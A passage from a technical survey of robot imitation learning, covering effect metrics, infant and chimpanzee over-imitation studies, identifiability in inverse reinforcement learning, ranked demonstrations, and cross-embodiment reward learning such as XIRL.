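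$$\big(x_L + x'_D - x_D\big) - x'_D = x_L - x_D,$$

which is just the distance between the starting points, here 40 cm. No final position satisfies both metrics unless the boxes start in the same place. A compromise is possible, since JABBERWOCKY can take a weighted average of the displacements, but with equal weights the robot would push its box 10 cm to the right and leave it at 70 cm. That is 20 cm from both targets, and probably no use to anyone.

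The right metric depends on why the person moved the box. Its absolute position matters if they wanted it under a shelf, but its displacement may matter more if they were making room for something. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, give examples from laying a table. Putting a salad bowl in the centre requires matching its absolute position. Forks and knives belong next to the plates, so placing them requires a further metric, *relative position*, which compares where an object is in relation to the other objects. Once one place is laid, repeating the arrangement for the next guest requires matching relative displacement and rotation.

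A single demonstration may not contain enough information to choose between these displacement metrics. They all give the same result when the learner's objects start where the demonstrator's did, so a robot tested only in that layout would look correct even if its designers had picked the wrong one. The error would show up only when an object started somewhere else. In JABBERWOCKY, the researchers picked the metrics themselves, but they suggest that repeated demonstrations, or gestures such as pointing, could help a robot find out which effects matter.

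The chosen effect may also be impossible. If the table in the example is only 80 cm wide, the robot can't push its box to 90 cm. In *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005) replayed a three-block demonstration from four other starting layouts. When the program tried to match relative displacement, the blocks ran into each other or the edge of the surface in three of the four layouts. The program pushed each block as far as it would go and then continued with the rest of the task. For some tasks it would be better not to move the block at all, and the metric doesn't determine which response is right.

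### Final states, waypoints and whole paths

Designers also have to decide how much of the route to compare. The number $k$ in the sum above sets the *granularity*, or fineness, of the comparison. If $k = 1$, only the end result counts.

In *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn distinguish three levels of imitation, using the example of chess pieces that copy each other's walks across a board. At the end-point level, the learner must match only the demonstrator's overall displacement. At the trajectory level, it must match the displacement of each move in order. At the path level, it must also match the squares that the demonstrator slides across.

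How hard a move is to copy depends on which of its effects the learner must reproduce. Suppose a queen slides two squares to the right. A bishop can reach the same square with two diagonal moves, so it copies the queen perfectly at the end-point level. At the path level, it must also stop on the square in between, which it can't do because that square is the other colour and a bishop never changes colour. A knight can reach the end point in two moves, but it needs six to stop on both squares.

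Waypoints are a compromise between the end state and the whole path. JABBERWOCKY places one wherever an object's direction of travel or orientation changes by more than a set threshold. In one demonstration this reduced 1,000 recorded frames to six points. The designers also have to choose the threshold, and a high one may remove a bend that the person made for a good reason.

Now suppose the person pushes the box along a curve because a glass of water is in the way. If the description includes only the box's final position and angle, the robot may push the box straight into the glass. The robot also won't know that the person has already found a route that works. Adding a few waypoints along the curve to the description would solve both problems.

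Reproducing the whole path would do so as well, but it adds constraints. The robot makes the detour even if there is no glass on its table, much like the robot that learned to walk around an obstacle it could not observe. If the path includes the time at each point, the robot must also keep to the person's pace. If it includes the angle of the box at each point, the robot needs a grip that can push and turn the box at once. This last difficulty arose in work on JABBERWOCKY when three small wheeled robots stood in for the blocks. The robots could follow the blocks' paths but could not match their orientation while moving, so the comparison left out orientation.

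A very detailed description of effects makes the learner meet most of the demands of copying actions, even if it leaves out the demonstrator's hands. A very coarse description lets the learner take routes that the demonstrator would have rejected. Designers can test how much detail to use, as robotics researchers have done by comparing rewards for the final pose with rewards for the whole path. They can also keep a coarse description and add penalties for side effects.

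### What infants and chimpanzees copy

Children and apes learn from demonstrations without anyone giving them a metric, and psychologists have run many experiments to find out what they select.

The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-old infants an adult who tried to do something with a toy and failed. In one case, the adult pulled at the ends of a dumbbell that could come apart, but a hand slipped off each time. Most infants who saw such failures completed the acts themselves, about as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. When a mechanical device made the same failed movements, infants pulled the dumbbell apart only about a sixth as often as they did after watching a person. None of the effect metrics above could produce this behaviour, because they compare the learner's result with the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator's dumbbell was still in one piece.

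*The direct perception hypothesis*, a paper on how people perceive intentions, treats such findings as evidence that infants emulate goals and not only visible results. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, are more cautious and cite work that offers other explanations. For example, a failed pull draws attention to the ends of the dumbbell, and an infant who grasps them may discover that it comes apart without knowing what the adult wanted.

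In a second experiment, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. For 13 infants, her hands were free. For another 14, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group used their foreheads, compared with 21% of the second. All the infants in both groups also used their hands. The researchers concluded that infants copy an unusual action if the adult seems to have chosen it freely, but not if her circumstances explain it. In *What should a robot learn from an infant*, Gergely attributes this to the *teleological stance*, a way of interpreting actions by inferring goals, without needing a theory of what the other person is thinking.

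The percentages represent 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14, so the finding rests on few children. Later evidence is mostly against this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that the blanket distracted the infants. When infants had five minutes to get used to it first, about 70% copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children in two studies, with the adult's hands either visible or covered. Half of the children in one study and 42% in the other copied the head touch, compared with 5% who did it without a demonstration, but they found no evidence of rational inference.

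*Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* adds a case in which 14-month-olds saw an adult with free hands hit a cup with her elbow. If they reasoned as Gergely and his colleagues proposed, they should have used their elbows too, but they used their hands. The evidence doesn't clearly favor any rival account either. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) raises similar doubts about the evidence for one of them, which holds that infants copy an action when their posture is like the adult's and the action has a visible effect.

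The rule that Gergely and his colleagues proposed could still be useful to designers, whether or not infants follow it. A strange step is more likely to matter if the demonstrator could easily have avoided it. To apply the rule, the learner has to know what the demonstrator was able to do, which is harder when the two have different bodies.

Horner and Whiten varied whether the observer could see what each step did. They used two boxes of the same design, one transparent and one opaque. An adult first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The adult then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. With the transparent box, the observer could see that the actions at the top achieved nothing.

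The observers were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two attempts, then repeated the procedure with the other box. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
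| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see inside the box and mostly stopped once they could. Those that began with the transparent box kept skipping the step with the opaque one. Two further tests supported the idea that they understood the mechanism. The same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach a piece of food over one that could not, and usually chose the unblocked rake when a transparent panel blocked the other. Each group had only six chimpanzees, but the drop in copying from 59% to 6% happened within the same animals.

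The children copied the useless step in every condition. Wanting to please the experimenter in person does not fully explain this, because she had told them they could do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, three-year-olds left out useless actions that the adult had followed with "Oops". Horner and Whiten therefore suggest that the children inferred from three identical, deliberate demonstrations that every step was intended. They also suggest that the children focus more on actions, and less on results, than chimpanzees do.

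Psychologists now call this behaviour *over-imitation*. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that many later studies have found it in children from about 14 months of age, and that there are several competing theories of why it happens. The contrast with chimpanzees has held up fairly well. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), which used a procedure similar to Meltzoff's, found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results while children often reproduced actions.

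The two species differ in what they tend to do, but apes can still copy actions. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* reviews experiments in which trained apes reproduced new gestures on request, though less accurately than children. Emulation also doesn't require the demonstrator to use the same method as the learner. In *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) gave chimpanzees a tube with a peanut at the bottom. The chimpanzees could get the peanut by spitting water into the tube until it floated up. Some watched a full demonstration, while others watched a person pour in water from a bottle, which showed them the useful result but not an action they could perform.

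### Steps whose purpose is hidden

Many real tasks are more like the opaque box than the transparent one, where copying a useless step looks foolish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) using cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for two more days before baking them.

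A cook who wanted to save work could boil the roots and skip most of this. The shortcut would seem to work, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. But some cyanide remains, and after years of eating the food the cook's family might develop nerve damage or thyroid disease, which nobody would by then connect with a missing step. Henrich adds that Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

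A kitchen robot might learn from a Tukanoan cook. If its reward depends on how the food tastes and whether anyone falls ill that week, the shortcut scores as well as the full method and takes far less time. Further training would only reinforce the shortcut. A robot that copied every step would produce safe food, even if neither it nor its designers knew anything about cyanide. The designers could instead wait for the long-term results, but then each trial would take years.

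Copying is most useful before anyone knows what to measure. Once somebody has identified the poison, adding the food's cyanide content to the effect description is the better solution, because the robot can then look for quicker methods that are just as safe.

The argument also depends on where the method comes from. Generations of cooks have kept the Tukanoan method while others changed or abandoned theirs, so an odd step in it has a fair chance of being useful. An odd step in one person's video of stacking blocks has no such history and may be a habit or a slip. A learner that copies everything will copy habits and slips too, because it can't tell them apart from the steps that matter. Some researchers doubt that people copy as faithfully as the argument suggests. In *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, Gergely and Király note that several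 recent theories make faithful copying of actions the basis of human culture, and they propose a more selective kind of emulation.

Skipping steps that seem unnecessary carries a related risk. The chimpanzees that saw the transparent box first also skipped the step at the top of the opaque box, which worked because the two boxes were the same inside. If the opaque box had contained a latch that only the stick could release, they would not have got the reward.

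A learner can sometimes keep a hidden step without copying the movements that perform it. A designer can write the cassava method as a series of waypoints: grated pulp, then washed pulp, then pulp that has stood for two days. A robot with no hands could reach each of these in its own way. The designer still has to decide how finely the robot must grate and how thoroughly it must wash. If the designer doesn't know what the steps are for, the safest choice is to keep the robot's pulp looking much like the cook's at each stage.

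## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

In the examples so far, a designer had to decide which effects count. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from the demonstrations. The learner assumes that the demonstrator was reasonably good at earning some unknown reward, looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour, and then finds its own way to earn it. This is attractive when abilities differ, because a robot that has inferred why a person pushed a box can push it with a different arm and along a different route.

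### Matching the demonstrator's results

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other things. Most drivers can demonstrate these trade-offs, but Abbeel and Ng doubted their own ability to write them down exactly.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the current state, such as whether the car has just hit another one and which lane it is in, and $w$ is a list of unknown weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the amounts of each feature that it produces on average:

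$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected total reward whatever the weights $w$ are. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's and $w$ has length at most 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$.

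The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without ever knowing the true weights. The algorithm works by repeated guessing:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

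At the end, a designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the learner can choose one at random before each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid, this method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simple forms of copying.

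In a driving simulator, one of the researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The table shows the collision results for four of the five styles.

| Driving style | Demonstrator's time in collisions | Learner's time in collisions | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
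| Drives beside the road, returns to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stays in the middle lane, ignores other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers crashed equally often, but only one was trying to crash. The inferred weight on collisions is about twelve times larger for that driver, who left the verge to hit cars. An effect metric that compared only how often they crashed would have treated the two drivers alike. Abbeel and Ng warn, however, that their theory guarantees only that the learner's performance will be close to the demonstrator's, not that the weights mean anything.

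Matching features is thus still a form of imitation. Christiano points out on Arbital that a learner trained this way will never do better than the demonstrator and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. The learner must also be able to match the demonstrator's features. A learner with a different body may need the reward itself, which the demonstrations usually don't determine.

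### Many rewards for the same behaviour

A reward that is the same everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Ruling out such trivial answers doesn't solve the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

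$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which policies are best. Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. To see why, let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The change turns $Q(s,a)$ into $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount and so leaves their order alone.

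Ng and colleagues wanted to help designers who add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A potential that rises towards the goal prevents this, because the cyclist loses by riding away whatever it gained by riding towards it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows something about the task, the only safe kinds of change are adding rewards based on a potential and multiplying the reward by a positive number.

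The same theorem limits reward inference. The demonstrator would behave identically under $r$ and $\hat{r}$, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

An example with two buttons shows the harm this can do. For the demonstrator, button A leads to a goal and button B leads to a dead end. For the learner, the buttons are wired the other way round. Being at the goal is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so the demonstrator always presses A.

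Now suppose $\Phi$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the attempt ends after one step at the goal or the dead end. Under the changed reward, pressing A is worth $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ and being at the goal is worth $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so the reward now comes from pressing the button instead of from being at the goal.

| | Total if the reward is for the goal | Total if the reward is for pressing A |
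|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator presses A | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstrator presses B | 0 | 0 |
| Learner presses A | 0 | 1 |
| Learner presses B | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on everything the demonstrator could do, but the learner reaches the goal with the first and the dead end with the second.

The learner makes this mistake because it stores the shaped reward as "1 for pressing A at the start", which is equivalent to "1 for moving from the start to the goal" only with the demonstrator's buttons. If it stored the second version, it would still press B, because the theorem holds however the buttons work. Many methods learn a reward for each pair of state and action, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) identifies this as a reason learned rewards fail in new settings.

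### When a learned reward transfers

Swapping the wires changes the *dynamics*, the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that each action leads to each next state. A different body does too, since the same command moves a longer arm differently. Several theorems specify when a reward inferred under one set of dynamics still works under another.

Most of them assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always. In the usual model, the probability of an action is

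$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of randomness and $Q$ also includes a bonus for future randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, under this model, the rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

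where $v$ can be any function of the state. With $n$ states, that leaves $n$ numbers undetermined even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. The formula also contains $T$, so the demonstrator's dynamics leak into any reward that somebody infers with the wrong $v$. For a demonstrator who always picks a best action, the ambiguity is larger still. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the 1999 theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. One such change is to lower the reward for an action that was already a bad choice.

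One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend solely on the state. Such a reward can't depend on which button is pressed, so it can explain the presses of A only by making the goal worth more than the dead end. Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward which explains the demonstrator's behaviour transfers to all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the demonstrator's dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

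The condition about links is easy to overlook. Suppose a demonstrator has to alternate between a kitchen and a hall. Adding 1 to the reward for the kitchen and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward for the hall makes no difference to this demonstrator, because the two changes cancel on every round trip. But a learner that can stand still would stay in the kitchen forever. Cao and colleagues, who give the general form of this argument, found Fu and colleagues' condition insufficient on some readings, because it also matters how many different actions the demonstrator has. If it has only one, its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

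Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This claim is too strong if rewards may depend on the next state, because shaping in that form is harmless under all dynamics.

Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner is trained to fool it. Inside the classifier, one function represents the reward and another accounts for the shaping. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. After inferring a reward from a healthy ant that ran sideways, they shrank and disabled two of the learner's legs. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. It scored 316 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −59 and didn't move forward. In a maze whose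 opening they had moved to the other side, the learner consistently reached the goal only with the state-only reward.

A reward that depends only on states works less well when the true reward also depends on actions, for instance if effort matters. On a simulated running robot with an unchanged body, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

The other remedy is to watch demonstrators who share a goal but act under different dynamics. If a second person had the learner's wiring and pressed B, a reward for pressing A could not explain both people's choices. Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics, or their discount factors, differ sufficiently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies this situation, with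 results for two and three environments.

These proofs assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which approximate knowledge could lead to the wrong reward. Two demonstrators prefer the same one of two states, but their actions have almost no influence on where they go next. Their dynamics differ enough to satisfy the earlier condition. But demonstrators with so little influence reveal very little about what they want, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour almost as well as the true one. A learner with real control over its movements would go to the wrong state if it used this reversed reward.

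Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$. For each demonstrator there is a set of reward changes that would not affect their behaviour, and $\theta$ measures how differently the two sets are oriented. If both demonstrators come within $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible score under the learned reward, then under any new dynamics the learner loses at most

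$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the task and on the model of the demonstrators' randomness. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times worse. With only one demonstrator, they could guarantee approximate transfer only to similar dynamics.

They tested this on a grid where wind pushed one demonstrator north and the other east. One test environment had no wind but shifted the actions, so each command moved the learner in a different direction, like the swapped buttons. The reward transferred better when the demonstrators' wind was stronger, as the theorem predicts. But the guarantee is weak in practice because, under the usual model of randomness, its constants grow exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrators plan, so the bound may require an unrealistically good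 fit.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work by proving that the same kind of ambiguity exists when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm. With fixed dynamics, the demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of entering.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration. The learner first tries every option, then asks for demonstrations under the dynamics where it still has most to learn. After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however many options there are. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how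 random the demonstrator is. If the learner ends up under dynamics that were not among the options, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations it sees. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

This approach suits a laboratory that can easily change the weight of a block or the friction of a table, but the laboratory can't give the demonstrator a different arm. The nearest substitute is to have the person operate the learner's arm by remote control. With enough of those demonstrations, the designers may not need to infer a reward.

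### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning should be most useful when the demonstrator is worse at the task than the learner could be, because the learner could pursue the same goal with fewer errors. But the behavior the learner observes reflects both what the demonstrator wanted and what went wrong.

Consider again the person who stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials. If the learner treats each result as a choice under the usual model, the difference in reward between a stack and a collapse must be

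$$r_{\text{stack}} - r_{\text{collapse}} = \lambda \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9\,\lambda.$$

The learner concludes that the person prefers stacks, and by maximising that reward it can stack every time. The model has correctly removed the person's mistakes. If a clumsier person succeeds in only 30% of trials, the same calculation gives $\lambda \ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85\,\lambda$, so the learner concludes that this person likes knocking blocks over.

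A better model would treat the collapse as an accident, not a choice, but the learner would then have to know the person's dynamics, meaning how steady their hands are. The transfer theorems don't remove this difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for imperfect demonstrators, as do Villin and colleagues, but both results include an extra error that grows with the imperfection.

Christiano has argued that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person only allows the AI to imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better, the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes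 that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. Predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help to choose that model, because many combinations of goals and mistakes predict the same behaviour. He thought that simple models of mistakes work well enough for driving from one place to another but would probably fail for designing a city or running a company.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formalised this worry in 2018. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$. The clumsy person's behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner paired with a reward for exactly that behaviour. It fits equally well a planner that always minimises its reward, paired with the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero.

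Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these degenerate pairs, because they are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A realistic account of a person is likely to be more complicated, since it has to describe both the person's goals and their biases.

The theorem rules out inferring goals without any assumptions about how people make mistakes, but it doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are hard to find. People infer each other's goals fairly well, and Meltzoff's infants pulled the dumbbell apart after only seeing an adult fail to do so. One modest assumption is that people are more reliable when a decision is easy. Under this assumption, putting a cup on the table instead of dropping it shows that a person wants it intact, but losing a chess game doesn't show that they wanted to lose. This assumption is probably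 enough for blocks and cups, but it helps less with Christiano's city, where nearly all the important decisions are difficult.

Another approach is to ask for a little more information. Daniel Brown and colleagues did this in 2019 with a method called T-REX, which learns from poor demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a reward so that the better of two demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ tends to have the higher total:

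$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}.$$

The learner then maximises this reward, and may do much better than the best demonstration. In seven of eight Atari video games, T-REX outscored the best demonstration it had seen, often with more than twice the score.

A clumsy person who can't stack blocks reliably can still easily rank a stack above a heap. Learning from ranked demonstrations assumes that people's rankings are mostly right, which is much more plausible than assuming that their actions are. It also assumes that whatever distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones will still distinguish better behavior from worse when the learner surpasses the best demonstration. If the better players in a game merely survived longer, the learner may come to value survival more than points.

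### Demonstrators who can do more than the learner

The learner may also infer the right goal but be unable to reach it. Suppose a person stacks three blocks, and the robot can't lift the heaviest one. If the reward is 1 for the full stack and 0 for anything else, the robot gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no incentive to stack two blocks neatly rather than sweep all three onto the floor.

The reward therefore has to rank partial successes, and a skilled demonstrator gives very little evidence about them. Someone who always completes the stack never shows whether two blocks are better than none. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that demonstrations don't determine the reward in situations the demonstrator never enters, and those are the only situations that matter for this robot. A demonstrator who sometimes fails is more informative, because the usual model uses how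 often each result occurs to estimate how much better one is than another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound likewise gets worse as the demonstrators become less random.

Potential shaping, which designers often use to reward progress, also can't make a robot prefer two stacked blocks if every policy available to it earns 0. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policies are best, so policies that were all equally good before shaping remain so afterwards. The goal itself has to include a preference for two stacked blocks.

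The right ranking of partial successes depends on what the stack is for. If the person is tidying up, two stacked blocks are most of the way to success. If the stack has to hold up a shelf, two blocks may be no better than none, and the robot would do better to leave the blocks alone and fetch someone. A common shortcut is to reward closeness to the goal, as XIRL does with a measure learned from videos of demonstrators with different bodies. But any such measure already ranks partial successes, and the full stack doesn't show which ranking is right because it looks the same in both cases.

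Christiano suggests getting the missing information from the demonstrator. For the video game in which the learner keeps trying and failing to collect stars, he proposes on Arbital that the human player find out what the classifier has learned, by inspecting it or by playing and watching what it responds to. The player then stops collecting stars but still tries to score as many points as possible. A new classifier trained on this play can't rely on stars, so the learner has a target it can reach. Christiano expects this to be much harder when people and AI systems move through the game in very different ways. He suggests that the player could then direct the AI's character with instructions such as "move to this point".

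The person stacking the blocks could demonstrate again without lifting the heaviest one. Someone tidying up would then stack the other two, while someone who needs to support the shelf would look for something else to put under it. If a new demonstration is impractical, the person could rank the robot's own attempts, as in T-REX. Both methods require someone to notice first what the robot can't do.

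## What robots learn from people with different bodies

A video of a person doing a task contains no robot commands, so designers must choose what a robot should learn from it. The robot could reproduce how the objects moved, how the person's hands moved, or a mixture of the two. Researchers have tried all three, and the results depend heavily on what the robot can already do.

### A measure of progress learned from many bodies

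One early method, *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), left the choice to a neural network trained on videos of several different bodies doing the same task. The paper's example is putting five pens into a cup. A person might scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. The movements have little in common, but both videos start with the pens outside the cup and end with them inside it.

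The network, written $\phi$, turns each video frame into an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers. It learns these by *temporal cycle-consistency*, which makes a round trip between two videos:

1. Pick frame number $t$ in the first video.
2. Compare its embedding with every frame in the second video, and average the second video's embeddings, giving closer matches more weight.
3. Compare this average with every frame in the first video, and calculate the average frame number $\mu$ of the matches in the same way.
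4. Adjust the network to reduce $(\mu - t)^2$.

The round trip returns to its starting frame if frames from the same stage have similar embeddings and frames from different stages do not. Nobody has to label the stages, and the bodies can work through the task at different speeds.

The reward for a new learner in state $s$ is then

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\big\|\phi(s) - g\big\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the average embedding of the final frames of all the videos and $\kappa$ sets the scale. This reward depends only on the state, as the theorems on reward transfer recommend. The learner also loses a little at every moment before it reaches the goal, so it does best by finishing as quickly as its own body allows.

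Zakka and colleagues tested this on a simulated sweeping task, in which the learner pushes three pieces of debris into a marked zone. They used four bodies: a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick and a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick could sweep up all the debris at once, while the gripper's demonstrations were more than twice as long on average. For each body, they learned a reward from 1,000 videos of each of the other three, then used it to train that body by reinforcement learning. The body learned faster with this reward than with other learned rewards, and in some cases faster than with the true score, which counted the debris only at the end. In another test, a simulated robot arm learned to push an object using a reward derived from real videos of people. The researchers had not yet trained a real robot this way.

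The method relies on good demonstrations. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, point out that failed attempts cause two problems. A failed attempt may lack some of the stages of a successful one, so the round trip has nothing to match. The final frames also no longer all show the goal, which shifts $g$. Suppose a share $f$ of the videos end in the same failure, with embedding $b$, and the others end in success, with embedding $s^*$. Then

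$$g = (1-f)\,s^* + f\,b,$$

so success is at a distance of $f\,\|s^* - b\|$ from the target and failure at a distance of $(1-f)\,\|s^* - b\|$. If more than half of the videos end in this failure, the learner earns more by failing.

Mattson and colleagues tried several remedies that use human judgements of the videos. One fits the learner's reward to people's preferences between pairs of videos, much as T-REX does. In another, people sort the videos into groups of similar quality, and the network matches frames only within a group. Rewards learned with these methods often worked for a new body, but learners still did worse with them than with rewards learned only from good demonstrations.

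### One video and a simulator

In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) needed only one video of a person for each task. They decided in advance that the robot should move the object along the same path as the person did, in whatever way suits its own hand. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, therefore does not have to learn what matters in the video.

The researchers scan the object and the table with ordinary scanning apps and build a simulation from the scans. They film a person doing the task with a camera that also records depth, and existing software works out the object's position and orientation in every frame. The robot then practises in the simulation, where its reward at time $t$ is

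$$r_t = \exp\!\big(-\alpha\, d(T^{\text{goal}}_t,\, T^{\text{obj}}_t)\big), \qquad d(T_1, T_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \big\|T_1 k_i - T_2 k_i\big\|.$$

$T^{\text{goal}}_t$ is the object's pose (its position and orientation) at the corresponding moment in the video, and $T^{\text{obj}}_t$ is its pose in the simulation. The points $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are fixed to the object, each at a distance $L$ from the object's origin along a different axis. $d$ is the sum of the distances between each point's positions in the two poses. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as $d$ grows, at a rate set by $\alpha$.

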